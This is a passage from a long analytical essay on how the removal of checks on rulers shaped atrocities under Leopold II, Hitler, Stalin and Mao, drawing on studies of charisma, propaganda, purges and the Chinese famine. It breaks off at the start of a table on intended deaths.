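The insecurity explanation is still tenable in a modified form. A dictator who has made himself safe from his colleagues has also destroyed the institutions that might have let him retire. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz (2014) found that personalist dictators are more likely than other autocrats to end up in exile, in prison or dead. Such a dictator may be unlikely to fall in any one year, but he has more to lose if he does. A proper test would need to compare rulers who have equally firm control in office but face different fates after it, and such rulers are hard to find.

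Strong evidence also shows that rulers respond to danger. Christian Davenport (2007) reviewed research on repression and found that governments facing protest or rebellion nearly always react with more repression, a pattern he called a law of coercive responsiveness. Fear and calculation explain this equally well. A ruler may arrest protesters because he is frightened, or because he expects arrests to work and nobody can punish him for ordering them.

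A ruler's security in office looks more beneficial when the outcome is economic. Jones and Olken cite work by Clague and colleagues, who found that property and contract rights tend to improve the longer an autocrat has ruled. Ottinger and Voigtländer cite evidence that economies grew faster under hereditary leaders than under others where constraints on leaders were weak. Both findings fit Olson's argument about secure rulers and their heirs. They are also consistent with more repression, because a ruler's interest in future taxes gives him no reason to protect a dissident.

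### One king in two countries

Leopold II of Belgium ruled one country with checks and another without them at the same time, which allows a comparison that is not possible in any of these studies. In Belgium, where he became king in 1865, his official acts had no force until a minister also signed them, and parliament controlled the budget. From 1885 he was also sovereign of the Congo Free State, which he held personally. It had no parliament, and the Congolese could not dismiss him or appeal to anyone who could.

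During Leopold II's reign, Belgium restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote, though richer and better-educated men received extra votes. In the Congo, his officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to collect wild rubber. They took women hostage until the men met their quotas, burned villages that refused, and killed people or cut off their hands. Historians estimate that millions died, but no census exists to settle the number.

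In *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007), Bueno de Mesquita used selectorate theory to explain why the same king ruled Belgium and the Congo so differently. He attributed the difference to whom Leopold needed to please, and argued against explaining the Congo by racism or by Leopold's character. In Belgium Leopold depended on a large and growing number of people, while in the Congo he needed only a small force of well-rewarded soldiers and agents.

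The comparison rules out selection as an explanation, since the same person held both posts. Insecurity is also a poor explanation, because nobody in the Congo was in a position to overthrow Leopold. But calling him a good ruler in Belgium gives him too much credit. His record there mainly shows what other people prevented him from doing or pressed the state to do, and is little evidence of what he would have chosen. Belgian workers won the vote in 1893, for example, when parliament passed the law after a general strike.

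Much else differed besides the constraints on Leopold. He never visited the Congo and did not have to watch what his agents did. Most Europeans of his time regarded Africans as inferior, and he may not have felt bound by any cooperative norm towards them. The new market for rubber tyres in the 1890s made forced labour in the Congo very profitable. Any of these differences might have led to atrocities even under a more constrained ruler.

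French rule across the river helps to distinguish between these possibilities. The government in Paris answered to a large electorate, yet in the French Congo its officials and licensed companies also used hostages and forced labour to obtain rubber. Accountability to voters in France did not protect people who had no vote. This is evidence against any theory that democratic governments behave well everywhere, but it fits the narrower claim that rulers restrain themselves towards those who can punish them. Racism is part of this explanation, because it is a large part of the reason Europeans gave Africans no say and so few voters objected.

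The Congo's later history gives Bueno de Mesquita some support. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled the country from 1965 to 1997 with the backing of a small circle and plundered it. He was Congolese, so racism was not his motive. But his rule killed far fewer people than Leopold's, so a small coalition alone does not explain the rubber terror.

A check on Leopold eventually came from outside the Congo. Missionaries published photographs of mutilated villagers, a British consul's report confirmed the abuses in 1904, and the Belgian state took the colony away from him in 1908. The worst of the terror receded, although forced labour continued. This is not a clean test of restoring a check, because plantations in Asia soon made wild rubber far less profitable. Adam Hochschild recounts in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) that Leopold had the Congo state's records burned over eight days before he handed over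 the colony.

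## How charismatic leaders mobilise a nation, and how much of it is their doing

Leopold had to pay the soldiers and agents who ruled the Congo for him, whereas a charismatic leader's followers often obey without pay because they believe in him. Max Weber, who turned "charisma" from a religious word into a political one, explained how this works in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922.

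Weber distinguished three reasons why people accept orders as legitimate. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief because his family has always ruled. Under legal authority, they obey whoever holds an office, but only within its legal limits, so a tax inspector can demand their accounts but can't tell them whom to marry. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person, such as a prophet, war hero, shaman or demagogue, for his gifts. Weber didn't mean that the gifts were real, and one of his examples was Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a swindler.

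A charismatic leader has to keep proving his gifts. A prophet must work miracles, a warlord must win battles, and their followers must benefit. If a leader fails for long enough, his followers leave him. Weber noted that even Chinese emperors, who inherited their thrones, had to do public penance after floods and defeats, because such disasters suggested that heaven had abandoned them.

The leader governs through disciples, whom he chooses for their devotion rather than their training. They have no fixed duties, salaries or careers, and live on gifts or plunder. The leader decides each case afresh, without any law to follow.

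Weber thought such an arrangement could not last. The disciples want a secure living, and sooner or later the leader dies. His followers may then look for a successor who shows certain signs, as Tibetan monks do for a new Dalai Lama. Or they may accept the person he named, choose someone themselves or turn to his son. Meanwhile the disciples become salaried officials or landowners. Weber called this the routinisation of charisma, in which obedience to a person gradually becomes obedience to law or custom.

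### Fewer limits and bigger gambles

Weber's theory implies that charismatic authority loosens the constraints on a leader. An official can refuse an unlawful order by pointing to the law, but a disciple has no law to point to and owes his position entirely to the leader. Followers who believe in the leader's mission may also see his rule-breaking as part of it, and so never disapprove. In the irrigation model, this lowers *q*, the chance that anyone responds to a betrayal, without the leader having to frighten anyone.

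The need for success constrains a leader, sometimes severely. But followers who want success may not care how he achieves it. If he makes them richer by robbing a minority, they can still count that as success.

It also gives him a reason to gamble. Suppose a leader's popularity is fading and he can choose between a quiet policy and an invasion. The quiet policy has a one-in-five chance of looking like a triumph and otherwise leads to a dull year. The invasion has a two-in-five chance of triumph and otherwise ends in defeat. An ordinary prime minister can survive a dull year, so she has reason to avoid the war. If the charismatic leader will lose his following after a dull year as surely as after a defeat, he does better to invade.

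This example exaggerates the pressure on him. Followers often blame a leader's advisers for his failures, and a leader with many past successes can keep his following through some quiet years. A defeated leader may also lose his life as well as his following. But he still has an incentive to gamble, and other people suffer most of the harm if the gamble fails.

Weber's definition can lead to circular reasoning. If a leader is charismatic because people believe in him, his charisma can't also explain why they came to believe in him. A desperate population might have believed in somebody else. Researchers have therefore tried to measure what leaders themselves contribute, mostly by comparing places where people saw or heard more of a leader with similar places where they saw or heard less.

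### Persuading voters who can hear the other side

Hitler's campaigns seem a likely place to find a large effect. He made 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his public speaking, and the election of March 1933. Total attendance, including repeat visits, was at least 4.5 million. Over the same period, his party grew from the fringe to become the largest in Germany. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether the party gained more support where he spoke.

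Hitler did not choose these places at random, so Selb and Munzert first estimated how likely each county was to receive a visit. Their predictors included the number of voters, the closeness of the previous result, the distance to an airfield and any appearances by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. They then matched counties within ten kilometres of a speech with counties that were about as likely to get one but did not, and compared how the Nazi share of eligible voters changed between elections. They excluded counties just outside that radius, because people there might have travelled to hear him.

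Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, and few were distinguishable from chance. The clearest effect of the early speeches was to lower turnout in 1930 by 2.4 points, and the Communists apparently lost votes as a result. Selb and Munzert suspect that Nazi violence around the rallies kept opponents at home.

The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler hired an aeroplane and spoke 21 times. IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise* puts his gain at one to two percentage points in the places where he spoke. He still lost to Hindenburg by about 16 points. Six days of speeches are not much evidence, but Hitler's speeches seem to have gained him the most votes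 when his main opponent was not campaigning.

Radio reached people who would never have gone to a rally. German stations broadcast no political programmes until 1929, when the government introduced pro-government news and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues compared areas with better and worse reception, which they predicted from the location and power of the transmitters. Nazi support grew more slowly where reception was better. They estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 percent.

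### Persuasion with the state behind it

Hitler gained control of the radio when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. An election followed five weeks later, and this time the Nazis gained more votes in areas with better reception.

| Election | Vote for the Nazis, or for Hitler as president | Effect of a Hitler speech where he gave it | Effect of radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | 18.2% | Near zero | Cost the Nazis 4.1 points |
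| April 1932 (president) | 36.7% | Gain of 1 to 2 points | Helped Hindenburg |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | Negative | Cost the Nazis votes |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | Near zero | Cost the Nazis votes |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | Near zero | Gained the Nazis 2.9 points |

The gain of 2.9 points in March 1933 was about a quarter of the party's total gain since November. It does not include everything the Nazis gained from controlling the state. In the same weeks they arrested Communist leaders, closed opposition newspapers and attacked Social Democratic meetings. This intimidation happened in areas with and without radio, so comparing them misses much of its effect.

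Radio gave the Nazis a new audience while their rivals could not answer them on the air. Nobody knows how much the Nazis would have gained if the Social Democrats had kept an equal share of airtime. The broadcasts also carried the whole party's propaganda, so their effect is a poor measure of Hitler's personal appeal.

Persuasion is even harder to measure once a dictatorship is secure, because people have other reasons to show support. To measure it after 1933, Adena and colleagues counted the Jews deported before 1942, mostly after other Germans had denounced them, and the anti-Semitic letters that readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Radio increased both, especially in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, such as those where Jews were massacred during the Black Death of 1348–50. But radio reduced both where Jews had lived without much hostility from their neighbours.

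Adena and colleagues conclude that the broadcasts changed some listeners' views and put others off. If the broadcasts had only shown people that nobody would be punished for denouncing Jews, it would be hard to explain why denunciations fell in some places.

Turkey provides a way to test the effect of personal visits by a leader who already controlled the state. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk became the first president of the Turkish republic in 1923, after leading the resistance that kept European armies out of its territory. By his death in 1938 he had visited over a quarter of Turkish cities to promote his reforms. One reform introduced "Pure Turkish", which replaced Arabic and Persian words with old or invented Turkish ones. *Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building* (Assouad, 2021) uses birth records to test whether more parents gave their children Pure Turkish names after Atatürk visited.

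She compared changes in the districts he visited with changes in those he did not. Because he might have chosen districts that were already becoming more nationalist, she repeated the comparison using only places that happened to lie on his route between two planned stops. A visit increased the share of Pure Turkish names by 0.45 percentage points, or 7 percent of its earlier level. The effect grew to almost 1.5 points after fifteen years and disappeared after about twenty-five. The effect was similar or slightly larger for places along the route.

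Parents may have chosen these names because they believed in the new nation, but they may also have wanted to help a child's career or protect a minority family. Assouad acknowledges that she cannot separate these motives. Her result shows that Atatürk's visits helped spread an official identity, but not how many people sincerely adopted it.

### The people who spread the message

The effect of Atatürk's visits took several years to appear, whereas it should have been strongest soon after a visit if his speeches had inspired people directly. Assouad found that the places he visited were more likely to get a People's House, a local cultural branch of his party, and that these houses also increased the use of Pure Turkish names. The effect of a visit was stronger where he met local elites and weak where he met only crowds. This looks like Weber's routinisation happening while the leader was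 still alive, since much of his influence came from the organisations he left behind.

*Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building* (Assouad, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found that Atatürk did more to spread the new language than his prime minister, İsmet İnönü, so another official might not have had the same effect. The earlier version also found that places with older nationalist clubs did not drive the effect, whereas the later version found that it was stronger in those places.

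Clubs also mattered in Germany. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) found that people joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more associations, such as choirs, bowling clubs and animal breeders' societies. Towns with many clubs may have differed in other ways, but it makes sense that members would recruit people they already knew and trusted. Boehm's bands used such ties to restrain bullies, but people can also use them to bring a bully to power. The link between associations and Nazi Party growth was absent in German states with more stable governments.

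In France, war veterans may have spread the message. Philippe Pétain commanded the French forces at Verdun in the spring of 1916 and became a national hero. In July 1940, after Germany defeated France, parliament voted him full powers, and his government in Vichy collaborated with the Nazis. Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2023), in *Heroes and Villains*, asked whether men who had fought under him at Verdun later helped to make collaboration respectable at home.

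The army had rotated most of its regiments through Verdun, and which ones arrived while Pétain was in command had nothing to do with the politics of their home towns. Cagé and colleagues found that towns whose regiments had served under him there had about 7 percent more alleged collaborators per head than other towns in the same department (a French administrative district), based on a list of some 95,000 names. In the 2020 version of *Heroes and Villains*, they report no clear increase for towns whose regiments served under Pétain elsewhere, or at Verdun after he left. This suggests that neither serving under Pétain nor fighting at Verdun was enough on its own.

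French historians raised objections, which the statistician Andrew Gelman describes in a blog post also called *Heroes and Villains* (2024). The army had mixed men from different areas in its regiments before Verdun. The historians found that, of the young soldiers recruited through the town of Châteauroux who had died by the end of 1916, only 10 percent were in the local regiment when they died. The list of collaborators was also incomplete and of uncertain origin. It attributed 9,403 names to one fascist party that had at least 40,000 members. The list averaged between two and three names per town, so a small difference in who compiled it, or how, could have produced the result.

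Cagé and colleagues replied that mixing the regiments would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. Gelman agrees that it would, on average, if the mixing was unrelated to later collaboration. But he points out that a smaller measured effect is also easier to confuse with other differences between regions. The towns in each group form large blocks on the map, so the study's roughly 35,000 towns provide far fewer independent comparisons.

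The voting results avoid the problems with the list of collaborators, so they are better evidence of persuasion. Towns in Pétain's group had voted much like the others in 1914, but by the first round of the 1936 election their vote for the right was 7.7 percent higher. Pétain had no regime then to reward or threaten them. This evidence still depends on the disputed link between towns and regiments.

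### How Hitler came to office

Hitler did not create the crisis that made so many Germans willing to vote for him. After the US stock market crashed in 1929, American lenders recalled their loans and Germany fell into a depression. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to more than 18 percent in 1930. Hitler was already a practised speaker in 1928, but the comparison is imperfect because Prussia, the largest German state, banned him from speaking in public until after that year's election.

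The depression also weakened the institutions that might have restrained Hitler. The centrist parties lost their majority in 1930, and the government began to rule through emergency decrees signed by President Hindenburg. Parliament had lost much of its control over the government more than two years before Hitler took office.

Hitler became chancellor with the help of a few men around President Hindenburg, not through votes alone. Hindenburg refused to appoint him after the Nazis won 37.3 percent of the vote in July 1932, and in November their share fell to 33.1 percent. The decisive help came from Franz von Papen, a conservative former chancellor, who negotiated Hitler's appointment with Hindenburg. Papen expected to control Hitler through a cabinet in which conservatives outnumbered Nazis.

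Those men would not have bothered with Hitler without a following. They wanted his voters' support for a government that had very little of its own. His popularity gave him something to bargain with, but it did not force Hindenburg to make a deal.

### What comparisons between towns leave out

Selb and Munzert go further than their evidence when they say that their results cast doubt on the importance of charismatic leaders to populist movements. Suppose Hitler's reputation had added ten points to the Nazi vote in every county, and each speech had added one more point in the county where he gave it. Comparing counties where he spoke with counties where he didn't would show only the one-point effect of the speech.

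They argue that his speeches had little effect elsewhere, because most of the press and radio was hostile and the party's own newspaper sold few copies. This is reasonable for individual speeches, but hostile coverage can still make a man famous. Cagé and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. They say they cannot measure Pétain's effect on France as a whole, and in this sense they call their estimates a lower bound. The estimates are a lower bound only if he pushed the rest of the country in the same direction.

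The bans on Hitler's speeches offer a rough test of his importance to the Nazi party. Several German states barred him from speaking in public in 1925, and afterwards attendance at the party's meetings fell and it did badly in state elections. But the economy was also recovering then, so the party might have struggled even if he had been allowed to speak.

A leader can also change a movement's fortunes through decisions that affect the whole country at once. In August 1932 Chancellor Papen offered Hitler the post of vice-chancellor, but Hitler refused anything less than the chancellorship. The party lost about two million votes in November and was short of money. In December Gregor Strasser, who ran its organisation and wanted it to accept a share of power, resigned his posts. A more cautious leader might have taken the lesser post and shared responsibility for an unpopular government. Hitler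 held out and became chancellor eight weeks after Strasser resigned.

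## Hitler, Stalin and Mao: which checks fell, and what followed

When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, other people could still stop him. President Hindenburg could dismiss him, conservatives outnumbered Nazis in his cabinet, and the army took its orders from the president. It took Hitler five years to remove these checks. Stalin and Mao each led the only party that could govern, so almost nobody except their colleagues could restrain them. If loosened constraints explain what the three men did, each should have behaved worse soon after a check fell, doing things he had already wanted to do.

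### Hitler: five years to unchecked power

| Date | How a check fell | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 1933 | After a fire at the parliament building, Hindenburg signs a decree suspending civil liberties | Police and Nazi paramilitaries jail thousands of Communists without trial |
| 23 March 1933 | Parliament passes the Enabling Act, which lets the cabinet make laws without it, even against the constitution | The government destroys the trade unions in May and outlaws every other party by July |
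| 30 June 1934 | The SS, Hitler's elite guard, kills leaders of the SA, the party's mass paramilitary force | The cabinet declares the killings legal afterwards |
| 2 August 1934 | Hindenburg dies, Hitler takes over his powers, and soldiers swear obedience to Hitler by name | Conscription returns in March 1935, and the Nuremberg Laws take citizenship from Jews that September |
| 4 February 1938 | Hitler replaces the army's commander and takes over the war minister's command himself | Germany annexes Austria in March and the Sudetenland in October, and Nazis attack Jews across the country in November |

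The Enabling Act needed a two-thirds majority. The Nazis had jailed the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, SA men crowded the building, and only the 94 Social Democrats present voted against the act. It still left two checks on Hitler. It gave lawmaking power to the whole cabinet, where conservatives could outvote him, but they never did. It also left the president's powers intact, but President Hindenburg was already 85.

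Army leaders helped destroy the SA because its chief, Ernst Röhm, wanted it to absorb the army. The killers also murdered two generals, one of them Hitler's predecessor as chancellor, and the army did not protest. Historians disagree about Hitler's part. *Hopping in His Matchbox*, in the London Review of Books, cites the killings as an example of Hitler's rapid and fateful choices, whereas Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, thinks he agreed late and reluctantly, under pressure from other Nazi leaders.

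In November 1937 Hitler told his senior commanders that he meant to go to war. The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, and the army's commander, Werner von Fritsch, objected that Germany was not ready to fight Britain and France. Within three months both had lost their posts, Blomberg over a scandal about his wife and Fritsch over a false accusation of homosexuality. Kershaw finds it hard to name any person or institution that could still have restrained Hitler after that, and ministers had also stopped meeting as a cabinet.

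Hitler had long wanted war. In *Mein Kampf*, written in the mid-1920s, he demanded land in Russia, and four days after becoming chancellor he told the generals that he might use the army to conquer "living space" in the east. His pursuit of war closely fits the loosened-constraint explanation. The murder of Europe's Jews is harder to fit. In 1919 Hitler wrote that the final aim must be to remove the Jews altogether, but for most of the 1930s his government pursued this aim by making their lives unbearable so that they would emigrate.

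### Officials who guessed what Hitler wanted

Kershaw argues that Hitler's own actions were not the main source of the escalation. Hitler did little governing. One of his adjutants recalled that Hitler usually appeared shortly before lunch, disliked reading documents and sometimes settled important matters without asking for the files. Hans Lammers, the only link between Hitler and the ministries, wrote in October 1938 to beg for an audience. He had last given Hitler a detailed report almost seven weeks earlier.

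Officials therefore had to guess what he wanted. In February 1934 Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the food ministry, told an audience that Hitler could hardly dictate everything from above, and that everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer". He warned that anyone who guessed wrong would notice soon enough, and promised that those who guessed right would one day see their work suddenly become law. Times Higher Education's *Was Hitler an author of evil* explains that Hitler's broad aims, such as the "removal of the Jews", left room for officials to compete with their own proposals.

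In occupied Poland, Hitler told his regional party bosses that he asked only that they be able to report, in ten years, that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, competed to do this fastest. In May 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. When other officials wanted to consult Hitler, Greiser replied that this was unnecessary, because Hitler had already told him to deal with the Jews as he saw fit. By then Greiser had recommended killing 100,000 Jews. The tuberculosis proposal ran into difficulties because officials doubted they could keep it secret and feared unrest among the Poles.

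Many people who worked towards the Führer had wanted similar policies before 1933. Shortly before Hitler took power, the German Doctors' Association had proposed a law on voluntary sterilisation. In July 1933 the new government made sterilisation compulsory. By 1939 Hitler needed only a few lines on his private notepaper to authorise the killing of disabled and mentally ill people, and doctors and officials killed more than 70,000 of them in two years. Others who worked towards him had no interest in the ideology. They could ruin a business competitor by casting doubt on his ancestry, or settle a grudge by denouncing a neighbour to the secret police.

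Removing the checks on Hitler therefore also freed thousands of people who could claim to be acting for him. In the terms of the irrigation model, *q*, the chance that anyone responds to a betrayal, fell for all of them at once. This part of the loosened-constraint explanation doesn't depend on Hitler's character.

### Did Hitler plan the genocide?

Historians have argued for decades about how far Hitler planned the genocide. Intentionalists, such as Lucy Dawidowicz, argue that he had meant to kill the Jews since about the end of the First World War and waited for an opportunity. Their opponents, such as Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen, emphasise what Mommsen called cumulative radicalisation, in which rival agencies tried to outdo one another and each measure created problems that seemed to require a harsher one. For example, officials forced Jews into crowded ghettos in Poland, then treated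 the hunger and disease there as a reason to kill them.

What the Nazis did before 1941 is hard to reconcile with a fixed plan for murder. They drove Jews abroad, and in 1940 officials drew up plans to ship them to Madagascar. But Hitler was actively involved in the persecution. Kershaw notes that Goebbels, by then propaganda minister, instigated the attacks of November 1938 with Hitler's express approval. In January 1939 Hitler publicly threatened that a world war would end in the annihilation of the Jews in Europe. Times Higher Education's *A last word on the Führer and Third Reich* praises Kershaw's later biography for combining "structure" and "intention", and most historians now accept some combination of the two. They still disagree about when in 1941 Hitler decided to murder the Jews, and whether he made one decision or several.

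Loosened constraints would explain nearly everything Hitler did if he had always intended to murder the Jews. But if he first meant to expel them and only later decided to kill them, loosened constraints explain why nobody stopped him, but not why his aim changed. The war is a likely reason for that change, since it brought millions more Jews under German control, closed the routes by which they might have left, and made killing easier to hide.

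Fear of losing power explains little of this. Hitler was popular with the public and most of the elite, and in Kershaw's view his position was more secure than Stalin's until the middle of the war. He ordered the invasion of the Soviet Union, and the mass killing that went with it, after the defeat of France, when his prestige was at its height.

### Stalin: a check that may not have existed

Before Stalin became the Communist Party's general secretary in 1922, the Communists had banned rival parties and, in 1921, factions within their own. The Politburo, the small committee that ran the party, could still restrain him. Lenin, the party's founder, wrote in January 1923 that Stalin was too rude and that the party should move him to another post. After Lenin died a year later, the other leaders kept Stalin in place, partly because two of them, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, feared Leon Trotsky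 more.

Stalin controlled appointments and took on his rivals a few at a time. He allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev to isolate Trotsky, then with Nikolai Bukharin to defeat his two former allies. The party expelled Trotsky and Zinoviev in November 1927. Bukharin, who opposed coercing the peasants, lost his Politburo seat in November 1929.

Six weeks later Stalin announced that the party would eliminate the kulaks, the supposedly rich peasants, as a class. The police deported about 1.8 million people in 1930 and 1931, and officials forced most other peasants on to collective farms. The timing suggests that Bukharin had been holding Stalin back, but the policy was also a cause of their quarrel. Stalin had begun to seize grain by force in early 1928, while Bukharin could still object.

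Stalin's earlier intentions are unclear. In the mid-1920s he sided with Bukharin against colleagues who wanted to industrialise quickly at the peasants' expense. Either he hid his views or he changed his mind when grain ran short. He was willing to kill before he ruled the country, and had officers shot on slight evidence at Tsaritsyn in 1918, during the civil war. But the biographer Stephen Kotkin argues that the struggle for power, and then the use of it, made Stalin the man he became. The idea that power changed him is hard to test because his opportunities to be cruel grew in the same years as his cruelty.

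The Politburo may have been one more check on Stalin until 1934, as an old story has it, but the evidence is weak. In 1932 a party official, Martemyan Ryutin, circulated a long document calling for Stalin's removal. Boris Nicolaevsky, an émigré who had talked with Bukharin, published an account in which Stalin demanded Ryutin's execution and the Politburo refused, led by Sergei Kirov, the Leningrad party chief. In December 1934 an assassin killed Kirov, and the great purges followed. Kershaw, writing in 1993, thought that Kirov had the potential to become a genuine rival. But Oleg Khlevniuk, a historian who studied the Politburo's records after the Soviet archives opened, found no sign of a moderate group or of Kirov leading one. The records cannot prove that nobody objected, because the leaders settled some matters in conversation.

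A better-documented restraint was the custom that party leaders did not kill one another. Defeated rivals lost their posts and sometimes their freedom. Stalin broke this custom in August 1936, when he had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot after a show trial. He had senior generals shot in June 1937. Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, said in 1956 that the police had shot 98 of the 139 people elected to the party's Central Committee in 1934.

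The terror soon reached people who had no part in politics. In July 1937 the Politburo approved an order that gave each region a quota of "anti-Soviet elements" to shoot or send to camps. The quotas for shooting totalled about 76,000, but local officials asked for more. Police records list about 682,000 executions in 1937 and 1938, more than nine in ten of them under this order and in similar operations against Poles and other minorities.

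Insecurity explains more in Stalin's case than in Hitler's. Kershaw points out that Stalin was one interpreter of Marx and Lenin among several, so a colleague could oppose him and still be a good Communist, whereas Nazism meant obedience to Hitler. But Stalin killed far more people at the top in 1937 than in 1932, even though he had fewer serious rivals by then. Khlevniuk thinks that Stalin expected a war and feared that hidden enemies would rise up behind the lines. The international situation gave him some reason to fear this, though there was little evidence that the people he shot were such enemies. He ended the mass operations by decree in November 1938, which suggests that he had been in control throughout.

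Kershaw doubts that cumulative radicalisation applies to Stalin. The Soviet government retreated from some radical policies in the mid-1930s, and after Stalin's death it settled into a static, repressive regime. Kershaw can't imagine Nazism doing this, because its aims had no limit and its institutions were falling apart.

### Mao: the same policy with and without a check

In 1956 Mao wanted China's economy to grow much faster. The premier, Zhou Enlai, and the economic planner Chen Yun thought the targets were reckless and cut them. Mao resented this but gave way. When he tried again two years later, nobody stopped him.

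In 1957 Mao invited people to criticise the party, was shocked by how many did, and in June began the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which silenced his critics. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that the party labelled nearly half a million people "rightists", and that their punishments included being sent to labour camps and collective farms. Many were officials, and criticising the state's grain purchases was one of the main grounds for accusation. In January 1958 Mao turned on Zhou Enlai, accusing him of standing dangerously close to the rightists. Zhou criticised himself before a party congress in May, and the same congress launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and factory output very quickly.

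This comes close to testing what happens when a check is removed, because Mao pursued similar aims before and after. It supports the loosened-constraint explanation, although other things had also changed. The Soviet Union had promised to overtake the United States, and Mao wanted China to overtake Britain.

Mao had not intended a famine. By early 1959 he was urging local officials to lower their targets and report honestly, and the party seemed likely to correct some of its mistakes. That July its leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Great Leap Forward's achievements but criticised its exaggeration and waste. Mao had the letter copied and handed round, then denounced Peng in front of the other leaders and replaced him as minister. Officials across the country then branded more than three million people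 "right opportunists".

That winter Kang Sheng, a security chief close to Mao, remarked that the Leap's critics included "one soldier" and "one civilian" (quoted in Schoenhals, *Yang Xianzhen's Critique of the Great Leap Forward*). The soldier was Peng, and the civilian was Yang Xianzhen, who ran the party's training school. Both were loyal Communists who wanted the same revolution with fewer mistakes.

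Deaths peaked the year after Lushan. In He and Wu's data, the average county lost 18 people per thousand in 1959, 28 in 1960 and 16 in 1961, compared with 10 to 13 in normal years. The famine had begun before Lushan, but Peng's fall ended the party's first attempt to stop it.

In 1961 and 1962 Mao's colleagues, led by Liu Shaoqi, imported food, closed the communal canteens and let peasants farm small plots again. Conditions improved quickly, as one would expect once others had restored a check on his power. But Mao had lost influence and feared that his successors would denounce him, as Khrushchev had denounced Stalin. This insecurity seems to have been a major reason why he called on students to attack the party in the Cultural Revolution in 1966. Liu died in custody three years later.

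### How fear falsified the harvest

Officials had learned from the purge of 1957 that doubting Mao's farm policy was dangerous. In 1958 they competed to announce impossible crop yields, which the party newspaper celebrated in hundreds of articles. According to estimates cited by He and Wu, national figures exaggerated the grain harvest by 88 percent in 1958 and 59 percent in 1959.

These lies killed people because the state based its demands on the reported harvest, taking 80 to 90 percent of the apparent surplus. Suppose a village of 1,000 people harvests 250 tonnes of grain and needs 200 for food, seed and animals. If its leaders report the truth, the surplus is 50 tonnes, and the state takes about 43. If they report 400 tonnes, the surplus appears to be 200, and the state takes 170. That leaves 80 kilograms per villager, less than half the government's minimum yearly ration of 165 kilograms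 for inactive adults in cities.

When officials couldn't find the grain, they accused farmers of hiding it. They ransacked homes, interrogated heads of households and withheld rations. The accusations protected the original lie, because admitting that the grain did not exist would have meant confessing to fraud.

He and Wu tested whether the purge contributed to this. They compared the number of people purged in about 1,400 counties with grain seizures and deaths before and during the Leap. The state was 11 percentage points more likely to leave people with less than the minimum ration in a county with 226 purge victims (the third quartile) than in one with 55 (the first quartile). The death rate in a famine year was about 28 per thousand in the more heavily purged county and 26 in the other. Officials in heavily purged counties also exaggerated their harvests more. The party had not replaced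 more county leaders there, so fear among the officials who survived the purge is a better explanation than the selection of more zealous ones.

The effect is modest compared with a rise of about 14 deaths per thousand. But every official in China knew about the purge, even where it claimed few victims, and a comparison between counties can't measure how much it frightened all of them. The main weakness is that the party did not choose its victims at random, though He and Wu adjusted for many differences between counties and found a similar pattern when they predicted the purge from the date Communist troops had occupied each county. They also had to rely on official local histories, which often leave out the number of victims.

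Ambition may have worked in the same direction as fear, but a well-known finding to that effect should no longer be relied on. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, reported that provinces took about 3 percent more excess grain, and that 1.11 more people per thousand died, when their leader was an alternate member of the Central Committee, who could still hope for full membership. The journal that published the paper, American Political Science Review, later issued an *Expression of Concern* (2023), which warns of possible errors that make the core findings unreliable and reports that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, retested the idea by comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line for full membership, and found a larger difference than among leaders in general. China had fewer than thirty provinces, so very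 few leaders can have been close to that line. Dali Yang and two colleagues also re-examined the original claim in 2014, in a paper whose title rephrased it as a question.

Mao could not easily find out the truth even when he wanted it. Suppose half of all harvests fail, and officials report success after every good harvest and after nine in ten bad ones. After a report of success, the chance that the harvest was good is 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent chance without a report. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called a related problem the dictator's dilemma: the more people fear a ruler, the less he can know what they really think.

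Some officials went further and stopped news of the famine from leaving their districts. In Xinyang, in central China, about one million of the eight million people died. According to the journalist Yang Jisheng, local leaders had the post office hold back some 12,000 letters asking for help. Leaders in Beijing learned the scale of the disaster in the autumn of 1960 and ordered emergency measures within weeks. But Mao was partly responsible for his own ignorance. He had heard of local famines earlier, and in February 1959 he endorsed a report that peasants were hiding grain.

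Stalin punished people more directly for reporting accurate figures. The 1937 census counted millions fewer people than he had claimed, partly because of the famine. He suppressed the results, and the police arrested the statisticians in charge and shot several. In June 1941, days before Germany attacked, his intelligence chief passed on a warning from a source in the German air ministry. Stalin wrote an obscene reply calling the source a liar.

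Hitler's subordinates had less reason to fear for their lives, but Kershaw describes a similar distortion. Hitler usually intervened in civilian affairs at the request of one of a few favoured Nazis, who had told him only one side of the matter.

### Which deaths did they intend?

| Event | Estimated deaths | Did the leaders intend them? |
|---|---|---|
| Murder of Europe's Jews, 1941–45 | 5.1 to 6 million | Yes |
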